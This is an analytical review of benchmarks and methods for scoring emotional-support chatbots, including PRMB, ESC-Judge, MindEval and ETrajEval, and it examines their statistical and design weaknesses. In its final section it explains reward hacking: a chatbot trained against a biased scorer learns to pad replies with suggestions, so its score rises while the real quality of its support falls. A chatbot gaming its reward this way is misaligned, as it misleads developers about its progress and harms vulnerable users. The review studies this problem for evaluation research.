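DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored highest on the best-of-N items, although several other models beat it on the pairs. As an LLM judge, it receives all five replies together, which may help it detect the flaws in four of them. The gap between the two tests averages 21 points for the LLM judges and 25 for the reward models in *PRMB*'s results, although the paper describes the gap as especially large for LLM judges.

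The developers also tried to improve three of the judges by changing their prompts. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step lowered its best-of-N accuracy from 63% to 58%, and showing it two worked examples lowered it to 60%. Adding retrieved knowledge about the therapy to the prompt raised it to 66%, and was the only method that helped all three judges. Newer models have since overtaken all of these judges and might do better without such help.

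### The best scorer did better in late sessions

The Allen Institute's model had an average accuracy of 75.8% in early sessions and 81.2% in late ones, which suggests that a long course of therapy is not enough on its own to make a scorer fail. Two of the Skywork reward models also improved slightly. LLM judges had more mixed results. GPT-4o-mini got 62.3% of the best-of-N items right in the first session and between 58.9% and 68.5% in the last three.

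This is good evidence that a scorer can handle replies from late in a therapy, but it doesn't show that the scorer used what came before. Late sessions involve different work, and accuracy varied with the type of work. The Allen Institute's model was especially accurate on requests for feedback (83%), homework (82%) and behavioural techniques (82%). Setting the agenda, reviewing the week and defining goals were harder, with averages of about 65% across the six leading models. If the easier types are more common in late sessions, accuracy could rise even for a scorer that ignored the history. Repeating the test without the summaries would show whether the history helped, but the developers report no such run.

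The improvement wasn't steady either. The model averaged 76.7% over all sessions, so the middle sessions must have averaged slightly less than the early ones.

The summaries also keep the input short, so the text a scorer reads for an item from the sixth session may be hardly longer than for one from the second. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that scorers fail on material from late in therapy, but it provides little evidence about whether they can read a long transcript.

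### Open rudeness and harms that build up

The six leading models were most accurate, at 85.8%, on pairs in which the faulty reply showed a therapist behaving badly, for instance by judging or belittling the client. Their accuracy was 79.4% when the faulty reply represented a harmful effect of treatment, such as growing problems or a loss of hope. *PRMB* concludes that scorers detect obvious misbehaviour more easily than harm that accumulates.

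The best-of-N results support this less clearly. According to the paper's text, the largest drop in accuracy from pairs to best-of-N was 20.9 points, for bad behaviour. That would put its accuracy at about 65%, the bottom of the range for the four groups of faults. But a caption in the same paper contradicts the text by listing the largest drop as harmful effects of treatment.

The items themselves are also limited, because a client's problems grow over weeks and one reply can only hint at that. A language model asked to write a single reply that represents "increased problems after therapy" may produce a less obvious fault than one asked to write a rude reply. *PRMB* contains no series of replies to judge, so it can't show how scorers would handle a case like the seeker who gradually learned to avoid his colleagues.

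This limit applies to the whole benchmark, which tests the choice of one reply in a long context, not the quality of a complete course of therapy. The difference also matters in training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) notes that a chatbot rewarded for its next reply tends to improve that reply but make the overall conversation worse.

Models can rate complete sessions. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate how closely therapists followed a treatment method in transcripts of real sessions. The ratings reliably distinguished cognitive behavioural therapy from other sessions in data from a separate clinical trial. However, recognising a type of therapy is much easier than judging how well a therapist delivered it.

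### What else could explain the scores

In the cases with a human counsellor, a person wrote the correct reply and a language model wrote every wrong one. A scorer could get many items right just by recognising human writing. A scorer that favours polished machine text would instead do worse than its judgement of counselling deserves. In the synthetic cases, a machine wrote the correct replies too, so authorship is less of a clue to the correct answer, but the "original counsellor" was not an expert. The developers don't report how many of the 118 cases are synthetic.

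Asking the same ten models to write some replies without a fault could have tested for this. A scorer that rejected those replies as often as the faulty ones would not be detecting the faults.

*PRMB* tested whether a high rank on its benchmark predicts usefulness in practice. Four language models wrote 16 replies to each of a new set of prompts, and each reward model selected the reply it scored highest. *PRMB* then ranked the reward models by how similar their selected replies were to the counsellor's, using BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the ranking on *PRMB*'s benchmark and 0.63 with the ranking on RewardBench 2, a general test.

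The reported p-values are consistent with a sample of nine reward models, which is far too few to distinguish 0.70 from 0.63. The check is also partly circular because both the benchmark and BERTScore reward closeness to what the original counsellor wrote. The two rankings would therefore tend to agree whether or not the selected replies were good for clients. An excellent reply that took a different approach would get a low similarity score.

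The summaries are another weak point, because they may omit something that matters later, like the seeker's sobriety in the earlier example. The developers report no check of the summaries' accuracy, and language models are not very good at such checks. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could pick the better of two sets of running notes on the same long material. In the dialogue items, the worse set had skipped some updates. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly in 68% of these items, where guessing would give 50%. When both sets of notes still led to the right final answer, its accuracy was 46% with one note-taking method and 84% with another that added topic labels to each entry.

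### Longer inputs

How much input length matters depends on how long the conversation is. Fifteen turns of typed chat, each with 30 words from the seeker and 60 from the supporter, total 1,350 words, or about 1,800 tokens. A 50-minute therapy session at 150 spoken words a minute totals 7,500 words, or about 10,000 tokens, and six sessions total about 60,000 tokens.

Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *LongRM* that LLM judges can fail well before that point. In one experiment, four judges chose between two answers to a question about a text. Most did well when the text had fewer than 1,000 tokens, and one was almost always right on single-document questions. At 4,000 tokens, all four were right less than half the time. By this measure, LLM judges would be fairly safe to use on a typed support chat but not on a transcript of a full session.

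But the decline was less uniform in a broader test by the same researchers, which covered seven kinds of task but, like the first test, no counselling. Llama-3.3-70B was right 75% of the time at 4,000 tokens and 60% at 8,000, while some other judges scored 0% from 16,000 tokens on. Guessing would get about half the answers right, so these judges must mostly have failed to return a usable verdict. The researchers found that long inputs often made judges ignore the required format or contradict their own explanations.

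Reward models that output only a number can't make formatting mistakes, and they seem to handle long text better. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) planted false statements or harmful phrases in replies of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, missed more of them as the replies got longer, especially those in the middle. A Skywork reward model was about as accurate on long replies as on short ones, but was best at catching errors near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that this difference by position comes from training, because the two texts in a preference pair usually start with the same prompt and differ only later.

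The reward model's task was made easier because longer replies contained more planted errors, at one per thousand tokens. The test also used only one model of each type. If the pattern holds for conversations, a reward model would give more weight to the end of a conversation than to the beginning. It might detect the suggestion to meet for a beer in turn 18 but miss hasty advice in turn 1.

A scorer that judges long replies well may not judge counselling well. The Allen Institute's model and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B both scored 71.5% on the main test by Huang and colleagues, in which scorers must pick the best of several long answers. On *PRMB*, the Allen Institute's model averaged 76.7% overall, while the Skywork model averaged 59.3%.

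### What truncation removes

Developers often cut or discard long texts before training, to save memory and computing time. This does not always reduce accuracy. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on preference data with the end of every reply removed. With one dataset, the model trained on full replies reached 75.9% on RewardBench. Keeping only the first 40% of each reply gave 76.4%, and accuracy fell clearly only when they kept 25% (69.9%). With another dataset, keeping the first half raised accuracy from 66.0% to 72.2%.

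For most of these pairs, then, the openings of the replies were enough to tell which one people preferred. Qi and colleagues see this as both a saving and a warning, since a model can do well on such a benchmark while learning little about the rest of the reply. The experiment also didn't test shortening a conversation's history. Cutting the end of a reply about travel plans may lose little, but cutting the start of a support conversation can remove the seeker's account of the problem, and cutting the end removes the outcome.

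Some developers leave out long conversations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, trained their reward models only on conversations of up to 2,048 tokens. By the estimate above, a typical fifteen-turn chat would just fit, but one with long chatbot replies would not. If the chats with long replies are also the more troubled ones, a filter like this removes some of the most informative examples.

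### Does training on longer material help?

Training on long examples helps LLM judges, up to a point. Tang and colleagues first tried two standard ways to extend the input a judge can handle, but both made it less accurate on short texts. They then trained judges on a mix of short and long examples in two stages, first to give well-formed verdicts and then to make those verdicts match their explanations. One small judge, Con-J-Qwen2-7B, improved from 31% to 58% average accuracy across inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and its accuracy on short texts stayed at 84%. Another, Qwen3-8B, improved from 38% to 62% but lost three points on short texts.

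Most of the improvement came on very long inputs, where the judges had often done worse than guessing. At 8,000 tokens, which is closer to the length of one therapy session, Con-J-Qwen2-7B went from 55.0% to 55.4%, and none of the four retrained judges got above 56%. Two reward models that output only a number gained about two points overall from the long training data.

Huang and colleagues found a similar difference between the two types. They sorted 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length and trained scorers on each group. Judges trained on longer texts were more accurate on long replies, but the length of the training texts made almost no difference for reward models. The reward-model result is the best evidence that a scorer like ESC-RANK might do better on long dialogues than its five-turn training suggests. But a long answer to one question has no second speaker whose needs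 change along the way, so the result may not carry over to counselling.

How training examples differ from one another may matter more than how long they are. Tang and colleagues made many of their long examples by taking a short text that contained everything relevant and padding it with unrelated passages. This teaches a judge to find important details in a long text, which would help with the forgotten sobriety, but not to notice a pattern that runs through the whole text, such as steadily growing avoidance.

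Li and colleagues come closer to addressing that problem. They point out that the two conversations in a standard preference pair usually differ only in the last turn, so a scorer learns little about how a conversation develops. They therefore had a language model continue the opening of a conversation in two versions, for up to five turns. In the worse version, the model kept answering a slightly different question from the one the user had asked. They added 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones.

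They then used the new reward model and one trained without the extra pairs to choose a chatbot's replies over three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the finished conversations and more often preferred those with replies chosen by the new model. Accuracy on RewardBench also rose, from 85.7% to 87.2%. But Gemini 1.5 Pro had generated the extra pairs, so the new model may partly have learned to match Gemini's preferences. And the worse version in each pair was worse at every turn, so a scorer could learn to recognise it by adding up the quality of single replies, without learning anything about their order.

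### ESC-RANK itself

No published study appears to have tested ESC-RANK on dialogues longer than five turns. Madani and Srihari criticise the length of its training dialogues but did not test it on longer ones. Kim and colleagues had suitable conversations, of up to 20 turns between their chatbots and simulated seekers, but used GPT-4o-mini to rate them.

The results from *PRMB* can't fill this gap, because they show that a good general reward model can choose sensible replies late in therapy, whereas ESC-RANK gives a finished dialogue seven separate scores. Fifteen turns is not very long for current models, so length alone may not make ESC-RANK less accurate, but the scoring standard it learned from five-turn dialogues still could.

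Finding the turn at which a scorer starts to fail would be harder than comparing its scores for short and long dialogues, because experts may not agree on how to label each turn. *DistressBench* (2026) tests how chatbots respond to people in crisis. Chatbots scored 0.685 on its multi-turn tasks and 0.742 on its single-turn tasks. To find out whether replies got worse as a conversation went on, its developers asked clinicians to label every turn. The clinicians' agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of about 0.03, although it had reached 0.64 when they rated the final turn of the same conversations. The developers withdrew the turn-by-turn analysis.

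## Does reading the whole transcript solve the problem?

A scorer trained on five-turn dialogues has to extrapolate when it rates a longer one. An LLM judge needs no rated dialogues, so some researchers give it the whole conversation and a rubric. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that scored single replies instead of whole conversations, although the assistants it studied handled transactions, not emotional support. The more of the session a fault spanned, the less often the judge caught it. One fault involved an allergen that had come up mid-session, much like the forgotten sobriety in the earlier example. The judge was scoring the tone of the final reply and categorized the problem as "brand voice".

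A full transcript gives a judge the evidence it needs, but the judge may still use that evidence poorly or apply the wrong standard.

### ESC-Judge compares two supporters of the same seeker

In ESC-Judge, Madani and Srihari first build a simulated seeker. A program combines a problem such as divorce or job loss with demographic details, a few major life events and traits such as distrust of therapists. GPT-4o then plays this seeker in separate conversations with two chatbots. Each conversation lasts up to 20 turns, and a small classifier ends it early if the two sides start saying goodbye.

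OpenAI's o1-mini reads both transcripts and decides which supporter did better on nine dimensions, three for each of Hill's stages. GPT-4o drafted these dimensions from Hill's textbook, and Madani and Srihari edited them. In a pilot on 50 pairs of dialogues, they reworded or dropped any item on which agreement between human raters (kappa) was below 0.5.

LLM judges sometimes favour whichever text comes first, so o1-mini gives two verdicts on each dimension, one for each order of the transcripts. If the verdicts conflict, the result is a tie. A win counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. The chatbot that averages more than ½ across a stage's three dimensions and all the seekers wins that stage.

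Madani and Srihari tried this with 25 seekers and three language models, each with and without Hill's guidelines in its prompt. Chatbots with the guidelines consistently beat those without them in all three stages, by the smallest margin in the action stage. In one example from the exploration stage, a small Llama model with the guidelines asked about the seeker's guilt and beat GPT-4o without them, which gave numbered tips.

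So the judge can penalise advice that comes before exploration, which ESC-RANK's rubric had no item for. But the chatbots' instructions and the rubric were both based on Hill's theory, so the experiment shows that the judge recognises Hill's method. A good supporter trained in another approach might lose. The rubric also follows the 2014 edition of Hill's textbook, and the latest edition has moved from stages to goals.

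### What 24 matches out of 28 can show

To check the judge, two annotators with PhD-level education rated 100 of the pairs on the same nine dimensions. According to the results table, the judge matched them in 86% of cases for exploration, 83% for insight and 85% for action. (The abstract swaps the first and last figures.)

These percentages come from only 28, 29 and 27 cases. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of matches in $n$ cases, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of

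$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96$$

For exploration, the judge matched the annotators in 24 of 28 cases, or 86%. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 69 to 94%, so the judge's true rate of disagreement with the annotators could be as low as 6% or as high as almost a third.

Even this interval may be too narrow, because the formula assumes independent cases and Madani and Srihari don't say what counts as a case. Their six chatbots form 15 pairings. If each annotator's choices produced one winner per pairing, each stage would have 30 cases, close to the number reported. The figures would then measure system-level agreement, which is what a developer choosing between chatbots needs, but the cases wouldn't be independent because each pairing would appear twice. Nine of the 15 pairings are between a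 chatbot with Hill's guidelines and one without them, and these are probably easier to judge than pairings of similar chatbots.

Before this pooling, the judge agreed with the annotators on 88% of individual verdicts for exploration, 73% for insight and 74% for action. The action figure is supposedly based on 322 verdicts, but 100 pairs and three dimensions allow at most 300. The separate results below add up to 245 verdicts for action, with a similar agreement rate of 75%.

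| Stage | Dimension | Matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Empathic understanding | 72 of 79 | 91% |
| Exploration | Encouraging emotional expression | 62 of 72 | 86% |
| Exploration | Exploring thoughts and narratives | 68 of 79 | 86% |
| Insight | Establishing trust | 61 of 73 | 84% |
| Insight | Assessing readiness for insight | 41 of 71 | 58% |
| Insight | Gentle challenges and interpretations | 67 of 88 | 76% |
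| Action | Clarifying the desired change | 58 of 77 | 75% |
| Action | Ensuring readiness and collaboration | 64 of 83 | 77% |
| Action | Brainstorming and evaluating options | 61 of 85 | 72% |

Empathic understanding usually shows in the supporter's wording, and a judge can find evidence of it almost anywhere in the transcript. Readiness for insight depends on timing. The supporter has to notice signs such as confusion or ambivalence and hold back an interpretation the seeker isn't ready for. The judge's 58% on this dimension has a 95% interval of about 46 to 69%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

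Timing doesn't explain all the differences, though. The judge did well on establishing trust before offering an interpretation, which also depends on order, and fairly badly on brainstorming, where timing matters less. The annotators may also have disagreed about readiness, which would have limited how well any judge could match them. As with ESC-RANK, the results don't include agreement between human raters, so we can't tell whether they did.

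### What happens to the ties

All these rates leave out ties. Suppose an annotator and a judge compare the same 100 pairs of conversations. Both pick a winner in 70 pairs, and they pick the same one in 56 of those. Both call a tie in another 10, and only one of them calls a tie in the remaining 20. The judge matches the annotator in 80% of pairs (56 of 70) when ties are left out, and in 66% (66 of 100) when they are counted.

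*MindTailor* (2026), which also concerns emotional support, reports that its LLM judges' agreement with human experts was 0.69 with ties and 0.77 without.

In ESC-Judge, dropping ties also hides the judge's inconsistency. If swapping the transcripts changed the judge's verdict, the pair counted as a tie and was excluded from the calculation. For readiness for insight, 29 of the 100 pairs are missing because they were ties or the judge's output was malformed. Agreement across all 100 pairs could be as low as 41%, or as high as 70% if every missing case was a tie for both sides. For empathic understanding, the range is 72% to 93%.

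Leaving out ties is reasonable if the goal is only to learn which chatbot wins more often, but it makes the results look too good if the goal is a reliable verdict on each conversation. Like a Bradley-Terry score, a win doesn't show that the supporter was good.

### MindEval scores one conversation at a time

Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025), in *MindEval*, avoided this last problem by having a judge score each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. They wrote the criteria with clinical psychologists, drawing on the American Psychological Association's guidelines for supervising therapists. Four criteria cover clinical competence, ethical conduct, how well the supporter understands and responds to the patient, and the relationship between the two. The fifth covers typical chatbot faults, such as wordiness and invented facts. The judge scores the interaction as a whole because a good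 or bad pattern may not show in any single reply.

The agreement study was better designed than ESC-Judge's because it also measured how well the experts agreed with each other. Four psychologists rated conversations between 20 simulated patients and three chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, and its prompt included five of the rated conversations with the psychologists' average scores. Pombal and colleagues then calculated how often two raters agreed on which of two chatbots had done better with the same patient, which would be about 50% of the time if they were guessing. Pairs of psychologists agreed 53 to 76% of the time (61% on average), and the judge agreed with individual psychologists 56 to 77% of the time (66% on average).

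The judge agreed with psychologists about as much as they agreed with each other, which is a low standard. Across all the conversations, Kendall's rank correlation averaged 0.24 between psychologists and 0.27 between the judge and a psychologist. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.24 means that two raters put a pair of conversations in the same order 62% of the time. Pombal and colleagues call values from 0.2 to 0.4 "moderate-to-high", a convention from machine translation research. Without one psychologist who agreed little with anyone, the averages are 0.34 between psychologists and 0.31 between the judge and a psychologist.

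The psychologists' comments are good evidence that experts notice patterns when they read a whole conversation. One wrote that the AI "kept patients in their comfort zone" and so reinforced avoidance. The earlier example, in which twenty kind replies helped a seeker hide from his colleagues, has the same fault. The study doesn't report whether the judge also detected this pattern, and a correlation between overall scores can't show whether it did.

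Pombal and colleagues used their judge to score 12 language models from 2025, each with 50 simulated patients. Average scores ranged from 2.2 to 3.8 out of 6. The models did worst on the criterion for typical AI faults, and they scored up to 5% lower with patients who had severe symptoms.

### Lower scores in longer conversations

MindEval's standard conversation has about ten turns by this report's count, or 20 by that of Pombal and colleagues, who count each message separately. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, also describes its sessions as ten turns long. When Pombal and colleagues doubled the length from about ten turns to about 20 by this report's count, scores fell considerably on all five criteria.

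They take the lower scores for longer conversations as a sign that chatbots handle them less well. That is plausible, but the judge could also have become harsher. A longer transcript gives it more chances to find a serious mistake, and a habit such as offering four options at once grows more tiresome with repetition. The simulated patient may also have become less realistic. The comparison with the psychologists doesn't separate long conversations from short ones, so it can't show whether experts would have lowered their scores as much.

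The drop still gives developers a good reason to test with conversations of realistic length. It appeared between the tenth and twentieth turns, which ESC-RANK's training data and test didn't cover.

Two other checks are reassuring. When Pombal and colleagues told the chatbots to use fewer than four sentences per reply, average scores rose, so the judge wasn't simply giving longer replies higher scores. With GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 86 to 91% of pairs of chatbots stayed in the same order. However, GPT-5's own rank rose by an average of 1.6 places when it was the judge.

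MindEval has no scenarios with an immediate risk of suicide or violence. Its developers tried a criterion for crises but dropped it because the models either responded safely or refused to continue, which left hardly any differences to score. A high MindEval score is therefore no evidence that a chatbot can handle an emergency.

### ETrajEval follows the seeker's mood

*EmoHarbor* (2026) objects that methods like ESC-Judge don't capture the individual user's side of the conversation. ETrajEval, the framework introduced in *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, comes closer. It uses a model to estimate the seeker's mood from each message, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and scores the supporter on how that mood develops rather than on technique.

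ChatGPT-4o played the seeker in 40-turn conversations with 18 chatbots across 118 situations. In some conversations, one or three upsetting events interrupted the seeker's recovery. In one situation, a colleague is slowly isolating an employee, who in turn 31 sees a photo of the whole team having tea without them. A Mistral model suggested stretching or drinking some water, and GPT-4o suggested creating a personal space, for instance by decorating their desk. A five-turn dialogue can't show how a supporter responds to a third setback after thirty turns.

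The framework has three measures. If $s_t$ is the estimated mood after turn $t$, and $T$ is the number of turns, the Baseline Emotional Level is the average mood:

$$\text{BEL}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t$$

This measure ignores order, as does the average of isolated ratings. A seeker whose mood climbs from 0.2 to 0.8 gets the same BEL as one whose mood falls through the same values.

Emotional Trajectory Volatility adds up the changes in mood and gives more weight to those that start from a low point. The original definition uses the probabilities of moving between emotional states. Forty turns provide too little data to estimate these well, so the extended version of the paper uses

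$$\text{ETV}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-s_{t-1})(s_t-s_{t-1})$$

A rise from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to the sum, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The idea is that helping someone matters more when they feel terrible.

The Emotional Centroid Position consists of two averages, the mood before each turn and the mood after it. The two averages share all but one of their values, so their difference is $(s_T-s_0)/T$, the last mood minus the first, divided by the number of turns. The paper describes this difference as showing how consistent the mood was across turns, but the moods between the first and last don't affect it.

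ETV has a less obvious problem. Suppose a seeker's mood falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and then returns to 0.5. The fall adds 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.15 to the sum and the recovery adds 0.24, for a total of 0.09. A seeker who stays at 0.5 throughout adds nothing. A supporter who upsets someone and then repairs the damage therefore scores higher than one who never upset them. Some algebra shows that this always happens:

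$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-s_{t-1})(s_t-s_{t-1})=\left(s_T-\frac{s_T^2}{2}\right)-\left(s_0-\frac{s_0^2}{2}\right)+\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(s_t-s_{t-1})^2$$

The first two terms depend only on the beginning and end of the conversation. The last term is half the sum of the squared changes, so every swing in either direction increases it. If two conversations have the same start and end, the one with the less stable mood gets the higher ETV, even though a high ETV is interpreted in the paper as rapid and stable improvement.

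Errors in estimating the mood have the same effect. If each estimate had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the errors would add about 0.4 to the sum over 40 turns. A real, steady rise in mood from 0.2 to 0.5 adds only about 0.2. The errors would affect the comparison between chatbots less if they were similar for all of them.

### What the mood measures assume

ETrajEval works only if a model can tell from a message how the seeker feels. It used a Skywork reward model that did much worse than the best scorer on *PRMB*, though *PRMB* tests a different task, choosing a counsellor's reply. The Skywork model correctly identified emotion as positive or negative in 90% of English and 75% of Chinese test dialogues, but these were everyday dialogues, not support conversations. The developers also removed neutral dialogues and kept only those on which the original label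 and all three annotators agreed. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the model identifies the mixed or mild feelings that are common in the middle of a support conversation.

The method also assumes some improvement in the seeker's mood. When the model reads a message, its prompt includes a guess about the seeker's previous mood, drawn from a distribution that starts negative and drifts toward neutral as the conversation goes on. These guesses are meant to remove the influence of stable traits such as personality, and they raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points in English and 2.7 in Chinese. The drift is the same for every chatbot, so it probably has little effect on their ranking. It is more of a problem for the finding that seekers returned to a neutral mood fairly quickly when nothing bad happened.

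A further assumption is that the next mood depends only on the current one. Someone who feels bad because the supporter forgot about their sobriety would then have the same chance of feeling better later as someone who feels equally bad because they are tired. This matters more for interpreting the measures than for calculating them, since the formulas use only the sequence of estimated moods.

The assumption that matters most in practice is that a better mood during the conversation means better support. Distracting the seeker was the strategy that improved mood fastest in ETrajEval. Distraction can be useful, but the seeker who was avoiding his colleagues would also feel relieved each time the supporter agreed that he could stay away. His mood might improve steadily for twenty turns, and ETrajEval would count that as success. A judge with a rubric item for avoidance could catch the mistake.

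### All three depend on simulated seekers

Reading the whole transcript doesn't correct for a simulated seeker that is too easy to help. Heo and colleagues' simulator beat both ESC-Judge's seeker and ESC-Role. Clinical psychology students preferred it to ESC-Judge's seeker in 69% of cases for natural language, 72% for authenticity and 62% for psychological plausibility. The largest drops in the students' ratings of supporters, described earlier, were 1.9 points for informativeness and 1.6 for suggestions on a five-point scale. ESC-Judge can give a seeker the trait "resistant and defensive", but a line in a prompt may not be enough to overcome GPT-4o's tendency to cooperate.

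MindEval's psychologists also complained that its simulated patients shared information quickly and accepted suggestions right away. When Pombal and colleagues compared these simulations with psychologists playing the same patients, the psychologists wrote most of the messages in which a patient didn't immediately agree or engage. *PSI-Bench* (2026) warns that simulated patients can also improve rapidly. ETrajEval is especially vulnerable to this because its score measures the simulated seeker's improvement.

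Better simulators are possible, but they are hard to check. In *PatientAct* (2026), human raters thought simulated clients had the most room to improve in how they share information and push back, and GPT-5.4 ranked the simulators differently from the humans on some qualities. Participants in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) rated the simulated patients' realism clearly above the midpoint of the scale, but they also noticed patients who were supposed to be ready to change and talked as if they had no hope. *The Average Patient* (2026) points out that seeming plausible to a rater is a weaker test than matching real people's answers. A simulated seeker could be convincing in every message and still recover far more predictably than a real one.

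### Finding the turn that matters

ESC-Judge and MindEval also rely on the judge to find the important moments in a long text. ESC-Judge's judge reads two transcripts at once, each with up to 20 turns and up to 512 tokens per message. Together they could total about 41,000 tokens, though most would be much shorter. As described earlier, some LLM judges fail well before that length, and GPT-4o tended to miss errors in the middle of long replies.

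*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this skill. It uses generated pairs of conversations about research papers and financial reports, with a flaw planted in one turn of one conversation. A judge got credit only if it identified the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. This is stricter than asking only which conversation is better, because a judge can get that right for the wrong reason.

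One of the hardest flaws to identify was answering an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant. According to the benchmark's skill and difficulty ratings, the best of the 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, would fully identify a typical flaw of this kind about 92% of the time, compared with 48% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 1% for the weakest judge. Opus 4.7 would fully identify a typical invented answer 98% of the time. Newer models may do better, and none of the material was emotional support. But giving advice before asking about the problem is a similar mistake, because in both cases the judge has to notice that a needed question is missing.

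Tang, Liu and colleagues tried four revisions of the prompt for Opus 4.7, including worked-out decision rules and step-by-step reasoning, but these didn't help much, and none raised it to the level of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. They recommend switching to a better judge instead. The best judge may also depend on the task. When the judges scored single conversations from 1 to 10 instead of comparing two, their ranking changed somewhat, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two orders. A model that works well for comparisons like ESC-Judge's therefore needs a separate check before it gives scores like MindEval's.

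## What happens when a scorer is used to train a chatbot?

A scorer that is good enough for measuring chatbots may not be good enough for training them. A scorer with a small bias can still rank existing chatbots correctly, because nobody built them to exploit it. Training, however, changes a chatbot in whatever way raises its score, including ways the scorer wrongly rewards.

### Choosing the best of 16 replies

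The simplest way to use a scorer as a reward model is to have the chatbot write several replies to the same message and keep the one with the highest score. In this invented example, the chatbot writes 16 replies. We can think of each reply's true quality as the average rating it would get from a very large panel of experts. The scorer's only flaw is that it adds 0.1 points for every suggestion in a reply.

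| Suggestions in the reply | True quality of four such replies | Scorer's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0, 2.8, 3.6, 4.4 | 2.0, 2.8, 3.6, 4.4 |
| 2 | 2.2, 3.0, 3.4, 4.1 | 2.4, 3.2, 3.6, 4.3 |
| 4 | 1.8, 2.6, 3.2, 3.8 | 2.2, 3.0, 3.6, 4.2 |
| 6 | 1.6, 2.4, 3.0, 3.9 | 2.2, 3.0, 3.6, 4.5 |

This scorer's ratings have a correlation of 0.96 with true quality, which is excellent by any ordinary standard. Yet it gives its top rating to a list of six suggestions with a quality of 3.9, ahead of a reply with no suggestions and a quality of 4.4. A bonus of 0.6 rarely puts a bad reply above a good one, but it can easily decide between two good ones, and picking a winner always means choosing among the best replies.

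Choosing this way still beats picking at random, because the 16 replies have an average quality of only 3.0. But if the developer trains the chatbot on the chosen replies and repeats the process, the next 16 candidates will include more long lists. Suppose that each suggestion beyond the sixth lowers the true quality by 0.05 but, because of the bonus, raises the score by 0.05. At 12 suggestions, the quality has fallen by 0.3 and the score has risen by 0.3, so a developer who watches only the score would think the chatbot was improving.

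Real scorers are far less accurate than this one. The best scorer on *PRMB* picked the good reply out of five only 67% of the time. The bias toward lists is also realistic, since ESC-Eval's rubric requires at least five suggestions for full marks on information.

### Scoring the latest reply

*Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* uses a version of that rubric in its reward. GPT-4o-mini rates the supporter's latest reply from 0 to 4 for empathy ($E$), information ($I$), resemblance to a human ($H$) and strategy ($S$), and the reward is

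$$R = \frac{E + I + H + 7S}{10} - 3$$

Information therefore has little weight, but the strategy item, which makes up 70% of the total score, also rewards quantity. A top score of 4 requires strategies that are "numerous" as well as suitable, so a judge that followed the wording literally couldn't give it to one well-chosen question. The instruction to the simulated supporter prevents long lists by asking for one strategy per reply and usually fewer than 25 words.

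The method builds a tree of alternative replies, starting from 100 existing dialogues. For each new branch, it simulates a few more turns, averages the judge's scores over them and passes the average back to the earlier replies. The judge scores one reply at a time, but a reply's value depends partly on the turns that follow it. GPT-4o-mini also plays the seeker and the supporter and rates the possible strategies, so any preference for its own style could affect every step.

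The developers then trained chatbots on pairs of high-value and low-value replies, making the high-value reply in each pair more likely. Because the judge doesn't rate the chatbot's new replies during this training, the chatbot has less chance to encounter new mistakes in the judge's scoring, but it can still learn the mistakes already in the pairs.

Three crowdworkers checked 100 of the pairs. For strategy, they favoured the high-value reply in 61% of cases and the other reply in 15%. For empathy, the figures were much closer, at 46% and 33%. High-value replies were 27% longer, though about as long as the replies in the original dialogues. After the chatbot was trained, crowdworkers were more satisfied with its replies than with those of a model that had only imitated good examples, by 62% to 19%.

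*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (AFlow) uses a similar method, simulating up to three turns after each choice. Its rubric gives a low strategy score to a step that comes too early, which lets a judge with access to the history penalise hasty advice. AFlow also trains the chatbot on every stretch of a simulated dialogue, so the value of a later point affects how likely the earlier choices become. Without this part of the training, the chatbot's F1 score for matching the reference strategies fell from 63.6 to 55.1.

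Five annotators with counselling training or experience compared AFlow's replies with GPT-4o's in 100 dialogues. They preferred AFlow's overall in 48.5% of cases and GPT-4o's in 16.3%. A hundred majority votes can produce only whole percentages, so these figures can't be exact, but the difference is large. The developers also rescored AFlow's dialogues with three different reward models and found similar trends from turn to turn. This makes it less likely that AFlow had merely learned the quirks of one scorer, though different language models can share a bias.

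### Rewarding the choices behind a reply

PEER, Wang and colleagues' support model, writes out three reasoning steps before it replies. It analyses the conversation so far, infers the seeker's emotion and picks a strategy. Wang and colleagues trained its reward model on 4,904 dialogues in which human annotators had marked each step as right or wrong and compared pairs of replies. They kept another 563 labelled dialogues for testing.

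A correct step earns 0.5 points, a reply at least as good as the reference earns 0.5, and a complete output in the right format earns 1. The quality of the reply determines only half a point out of three. One advantage is that a reply earns nothing extra for beating the reference by a wide margin, so PEER has less incentive to push any feature to an extreme.

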